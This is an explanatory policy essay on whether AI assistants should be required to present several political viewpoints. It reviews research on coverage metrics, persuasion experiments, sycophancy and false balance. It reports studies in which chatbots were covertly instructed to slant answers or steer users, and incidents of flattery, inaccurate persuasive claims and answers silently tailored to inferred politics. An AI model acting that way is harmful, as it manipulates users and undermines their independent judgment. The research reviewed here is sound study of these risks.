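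Test questions also differ from real ones because they don't come from a particular user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared AI answers with the range of claims in online discussions, and found that models covered fewer views once the user's own belief was known. An assistant that remembers its users' politics could therefore pass an official test while giving most of them narrower answers every day. A regulator could check real conversations instead, as OpenAI did with its sample, but officials would then be reading people's political questions to a chatbot.

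### Who supplies the list of views

Every coverage score depends on a reference list of viewpoints. The views in OvertonBench came from Americans, and one question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, which makes little sense in Britain or France. None of the four studies of Overton pluralism that met Wu and Bodhwani's strictest criteria compared countries or looked at particular groups within a population. A French or Kenyan regulator would have to write its own list from scratch.

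Sometimes an AI model writes the list of reference views. Fu and colleagues used such a list after people had reviewed it, and they acknowledge that it may favour the values of majority groups. Even in OvertonBench, an AI model wrote the statements that the first participants voted on for the 45 everyday questions. A mandate built this way would teach assistants the range of opinion that an earlier model predicted, and they would get no credit for presenting an opinion that model had left out.

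Another option is to rely on experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes editorial standards that senior experts wrote for political answers, with named rules and examples of answers that pass and fail. Each answer either passes or fails on "approximate neutrality", and the standards differ by type of request. They resemble Ofcom's guidance more than a score, and a company could use them to see what to change. But the rules follow the norms of government agencies, political institutions and major news organisations, which some critics of AI bias distrust. The analysis of which way failing answers lean covers only the American left and right.

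Translating an American test would not solve the problem either. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the neutral point as the choice of model did. The effect of language differed by topic, so a regulator could not correct for it by adjusting every score in a language by the same amount. The study used only one set of translations, and part of the effect may come from their wording. Still, an assistant that passes in English may need a separate test in Swahili or Thai, and people who ask in those languages are the least able to compare its answers with the English ones.

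### Keeping facts out

The researchers avoided false balance by leaving out factual questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues hand-picked everyday questions that call for a value judgment. They also started with 30 political questions and dropped half, including those on which nearly everyone agreed. Stray and colleagues would ask whether someone favours a carbon tax, but not whether the climate is changing.

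A legal duty could not be limited to such carefully chosen questions, because users mix facts and values in one sentence. Someone who asks whether car-free streets are worth it wants to know both what happened to shop sales in other cities and which considerations matter more. The regulator would have to separate the factual part from the value judgment, with something like Ofcom's test of whether a matter is "broadly settled", before anyone could calculate a score.

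The formulas would not by themselves keep false views out of an answer. Despite its name, validity measures only whether people hold a view, and many people hold false ones. If a tenth of the population believes that vaccines cause autism, an answer that presents this as a reasonable position scores higher on coverage than an accurate answer that rejects it, and loses no validity. Stray and colleagues suggest that seeking approval from both sides might encourage accuracy, since each side would object to the other's falsehoods. They have not tested this, and it could not work for a falsehood that both sides believe.

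## What balanced and slanted AI answers do to users

A viewpoint mandate is supposed to help the people who read AI answers, but scores for coverage and slant describe only the answers. Researchers have tested slanted chatbots on tens of thousands of people and balanced ones on far fewer, usually as the comparison group in a study of something else.

### Chatbots that take a side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot without being told that it might be slanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, liberal for some participants and conservative for others. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then decided. Democrats who had the conservative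 chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 points on average and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who had the liberal one cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

Participants who recognised the slant moved about as much as those who missed it. Writing aids may have a similar influence. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people whose AI writing assistant suggested text favouring one side were more likely to adopt that side, according to *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Fisher and colleagues note that studies of suggested text have given mixed results.

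Two much larger projects appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the *Science* project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The typical chat moved them 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

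Models were most persuasive when told to supply information and evidence. They moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the models that made the most factual claims also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both projects, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

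*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for a leading candidate in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a reader's summary of the article. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), stress that the chatbots made more errors for one side than for the other even when instructed to be truthful. An answer with one paragraph for each side could have the same imbalance in errors, and its even layout would hide it from users.

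Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the position of a chatbot instructed to persuade them. They detected no effect when the same models were used without that instruction. The mild lean of an ordinary assistant therefore probably doesn't change many minds in one conversation. A duty to present several viewpoints would matter most if a company slanted its assistant on purpose.

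### Eight weeks of hidden remarks

People in persuasion experiments discuss a subject that the researchers chose. In May 2025 Grok gave a crude demonstration of how a company's assistant might raise a subject itself, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler version. (Kalla also ran the experiment that paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN.)

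In one experiment, 3,160 registered voters spent four weeks using an AI assistant built for the study, with web search and a phone version. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

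In a separate test before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that either praised it or gave a balanced account of its pros and cons.

| Comparison | Difference in attitude, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden remarks, against an ordinary assistant | 0.034 |
| One openly persuasive conversation, against a chat on another subject | 0.36 |
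| Favourable assistant on social media, against a balanced one | 0.168 |
| The same comparison, three weeks later | 0.101 |

In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden remarks would have shifted about one voter in a hundred and the open conversation about one in five. The hidden remarks had little effect partly because the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But people whose habits gave the assistant more chances shifted no more than the rest, so this was not the only reason. The remarks may also have had less effect because they were much shorter than a debate.

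Participants also rated the slanted assistant as slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and said they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They did not use it less during the study, but the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week.

This is good evidence that a company would struggle to change opinions by slipping politics into conversations about something else. It is weaker evidence about elections, because few Americans have firm views on basic income, and because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, while a determined company could also change its training.

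The social media test is closer to what a mandate would change, since it replaced a slanted account with a balanced one on a subject already under discussion. The difference in their effects was modest, and more than half of it remained after three weeks. But every participant talked with an assistant, so the test didn't measure how much the balanced one moved people compared with no assistant.

Telling users about a slant is an alternative to banning it. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot persuades people less when they learn that it is meant to persuade them. This finding supports the FTC's preference for disclosure over balance.

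### What readers get from both sides

Song and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that included a balanced chatbot as a separate condition. Each of the 83 participants used a chatbot that presented both sides of a social issue, always disagreed with them or always agreed with them, and then discussed the issue with another person. Of those who used the balanced chatbot, 31% changed their opinion during the chat, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 59% for the opposing one.

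People trusted the balanced chatbot most, rating it 5.49 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.17 for the agreeing chatbot and 4.56 for the opposing one. Some described the opposing chatbot as pushy, but users also praised its reasoning and said it made them reconsider. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the result could easily change in a larger study. If it holds, a balanced assistant keeps people's trust but prompts less rethinking than one that argues against them.

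More rethinking does not necessarily improve epistemic autonomy. Someone who gives up a sound opinion after a short argument with a relentless opponent may not have reasoned well. A better test of autonomy is whether people can state the reasons on each side and connect them to their own view, but researchers have seldom measured this.

*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a search engine, not a balanced answer with a one-sided one. The 194 participants listed arguments for and against a proposal, such as compulsory school uniforms or a ban on bottled water. They then researched the subject with one of the two tools and wrote a new list and a short explanation of their position. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored the explanation for coherence and for the perspectives it mentioned. Neither measure differed significantly between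 the tools.

The topics were old debates, so many participants may already have heard the main arguments. A list of views would probably teach people more about an unfamiliar local proposal, such as closing a particular street to cars, than about school uniforms. However, Yu and colleagues cite experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. An assistant that summarises three positions might therefore leave readers able to name them but with little understanding of the arguments behind them.

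In Stray and colleagues' study of political neutrality, some readers described learning a reason they hadn't considered. One wrote about an answer on the minimum wage, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well." That was an ordinary answer, not one the researchers had designed to be balanced. The study recorded what people thought of the answers but did not test what they knew afterwards.

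Supporters of a mandate can cite evidence that slanted conversations change opinions, and reasonable evidence that people accept balanced ones, but almost none that balanced answers improve understanding. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people balanced or one-sided answers to their own questions and tests their knowledge of both sides weeks later.

### How much agreement people want

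If people wanted an assistant that agreed with everything they said, they would leave a balanced one for a more flattering rival. A model's tendency to flatter users and support what they already think is usually called *sycophancy*.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions on subjects from investments to public policy. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI model. The model offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with the model than if they did not. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chats would move people further apart.

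The likely explanation is that people learned something from the model and discounted its flattery. Their choices converged more when the model gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. This correlation does not prove that the extra arguments caused the change, but it suggests that an answer can help without giving both sides equal space.

When the researchers made the model more flattering, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. People apparently did not want more agreement than assistants already give, but they may not want much less either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed opinions with an assistant that played an "objective" persona rated their satisfaction at 3.76 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary assistant, and they trusted it less.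 People changed their opinion ratings about equally often with every persona, in roughly 37% of discussions. Less flattery seems to have made people like the assistant less without affecting how often they changed their minds.

Stray and colleagues found a smaller penalty for balance. Only 4% of the balanced answers got very low marks, compared with 14% of the one-sided answers. That comparison overstates the advantage of balance, because many readers of the one-sided answers were getting the other side's case, which would not happen to someone who chose a partisan assistant. A fairer comparison is with answers on the reader's own side. Balanced answers got only slightly less approval than those, except on a few issues such as abortion. Most people would probably tolerate balanced answers on most subjects but resent them on the few they care about most.

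### How often politics comes up

Most conversations with AI assistants don't involve contested questions. Free Systems reports in *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude and ranked 66th of 189 topics. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

A wider definition gives a higher figure. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count for the last week of September 2026, in which 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Elections and voting accounted for 0.51%, and requests for a voting recommendation for about 0.01%. Someone who has ten conversations a week would have two or three about politics a year on the narrow definition and about 30 on the wide one. More than a billion people use these assistants, so even the narrow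 figure means many conversations, but any one person would have few chances to see a balanced answer.

Free Systems found that the political share of AI use rose by about 20% in states that held primary elections in May 2026. *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (NPR, 2026) reported that some Americans were researching their ballots with AI, and some were asking it to help them choose. These people may benefit most from seeing an argument they haven't come across. But people who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most engaged, and Velez and colleagues point out that engaged people's attitudes are usually the hardest to change.

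### Leaving the balanced assistant

Television viewers avoided required programmes by changing the channel. A chatbot user can change what the channel broadcasts.

The simplest way to get a slanted answer is to ask for one. A Californian who described herself as a liberal Democrat told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she had asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. It gave her voter guides and, when she was torn over the mayoral race, advised her to vote for the incumbent. She knew her own values and wanted help acting on them, so the Republican's case would have been irrelevant. A mandate that overrode her request would be paternalistic.

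With custom instructions, a user writes a request once, such as "I am a conservative, so leave out the liberal arguments," and the service passes it to the model in later conversations. The memory feature can have the same effect without the user deciding anything, because it stores things mentioned in earlier conversations and uses them later. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used both features to enter statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers followed the politics that the statements implied, and the recommendations even included going to church. With no statements entered, the answers were closest to those that followed the Democratic statements.

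Users who tell an assistant in writing to leave out one side have chosen that slant, but a user who once mentioned church has not, and she may never learn that the assistant remembered the remark and changed its answers. A law could let users choose a perspective in writing and still forbid companies to infer one. The Energy Department's contract clause makes roughly this distinction for the department's own staff.

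Downloadable models are harder to regulate. Their developers publish the file of numbers that makes up the model, and anyone with suitable equipment can copy and run it. The law can set rules for the company that publishes the file, but users can then write new instructions or retrain the model, and no company sees the answers. Even a small model can be made more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised its effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. An activist group could build a persuasive partisan assistant the same way.

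Users can also switch services easily. Velez and colleagues asked people who already used an assistant to have it write a description of their preferences that their new platform could follow.

Researchers have published little on how many people would switch to an openly partisan assistant. The number who already use one is not well known, and the experiments on preference assigned people a chatbot instead of letting them choose. Balanced answers lowered approval modestly, which suggests that most people would stay with a convenient default. Those who left would probably be the strongest partisans, who were also the most likely to find a second view new.

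### When a list of views helps a person reason

In the *Science* commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes an ideal in which voters weigh the evidence for a range of viewpoints and follow the better argument. She adds that this works only if they can get reliable information about many positions. A list of viewpoints helps users form their own judgments when the question is open and the reasons given are sound.

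Car-free streets meet the first condition. A resident who learns that a city can exempt disabled drivers can benefit without changing her mind. She may now support the plan with an exemption, or support it as it stands while knowing how it burdens other people.

Scanlon's account of autonomy also requires that a user have reasons to trust the assistant, and this second condition is harder for her to check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students discussed questions with an assistant that had earlier been helpful, unhelpful or a mixture. When they received no feedback on their answers, their confidence moved towards the assistant's position by 46, 45 and 43 percentage points, so its record made no real difference. When they did receive feedback, they learned to rely less on the unhelpful assistant. Feedback can therefore give users reasons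 for trust, but they get none on questions of value, such as whether clean air matters more than a shopkeeper's income. This is an argument for including a competing view in the answer, because users won't learn from experience that they needed one.

A list of viewpoints can also influence readers through its framing. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested seemingly neutral chatbots given a value-laden frame, such as fiscal conservatism, and found that such framing can shape people's budget preferences without open partisanship. An answer that presents all three positions on car-free streets as questions of cost likewise encourages readers to judge them by cost.

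Presenting a second view on a settled question can do harm. For example, the trails behind aircraft are condensation, so an accurate answer to someone who asks whether they contain chemicals that alter behaviour has only one side. Accurate one-sided answers can reduce false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. However, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued for conspiracy theories and raised belief in them by about as much as accurate conversations lowered it.

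No one seems to have tested how users respond to an AI answer that gives a conspiracy theory and its rebuttal a paragraph each. But *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) repeats a long-standing warning from science communication research that presenting a settled question as a debate weakens people's sense of how much scientists agree. It also found that false balance was not the main way current models failed when users were sceptical of science. A badly drafted mandate could therefore introduce false balance, which assistants now mostly avoid.

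An assistant with a reputation for fairness on open questions such as abortion may be better able to convince people about settled ones such as vaccines. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some people that ChatGPT favoured the other party before the chatbot tried to correct a false belief. The correction was 28% less effective than it was for people who had received a neutral message. However, politicians can call an assistant biased even if its answers are fair, so balance would protect its reputation only partly.

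### On request or by default

Many people ask AI models for opposing views even when no rule requires the models to offer them. Fisher and colleagues had participants ask a model about unfamiliar subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About 81% of first questions were of the kind "What is it?", and participants often asked for the pros and cons next. Only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion, compared with 48% when the task was to divide a budget. People seem to want information while learning about a subject and advice once they have to decide.

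Conversation suits this better than a fixed list. In a study of a voting-advice chatbot, *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users valued being able to ask for more detail on whatever interested them. Some said that its counterarguments had opened their minds, while others worried that it echoed their opinions. Users can also ask a chatbot to play an opponent. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), short conversations with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party made people less hostile to that party. Song and colleagues' opposing chatbot also prompted more rethinking than their balanced one. An assistant that argues the other side well when asked may therefore do more for a willing user than an unrequested summary of both sides.

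Giving other views only on request has a serious weakness, because people cannot ask for a reason they do not know exists. The resident who has never thought about disabled drivers will not ask about exemptions, and a general request for "the other side" may get her only the case for keeping the cars. Volunteers in a study, who have to think of something to type, probably also ask for pros and cons more often than people in a hurry at home.

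The two approaches are compatible if the default answer is short. When a user asks a neutral question about car-free streets, an assistant could report what is known about trade and air quality, give each main position with its strongest reason, and offer to argue any of them in full. If the user asked for the best case for expansion, the assistant would give only that case and keep the facts accurate. It would follow any standing instruction from the user, but would not infer the user's politics from old conversations. People who already knew the arguments would have to read a few extra sentences.

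Researchers could test this design against an assistant that offers other views only on request. They could randomly assign several thousand regular users to one or the other and ask them a month later for the strongest argument against their own position on a subject they had discussed. The platform that Velez and colleagues built would suit such a trial, but at the rates they recorded, most participants would hardly discuss politics in that month unless paid to.
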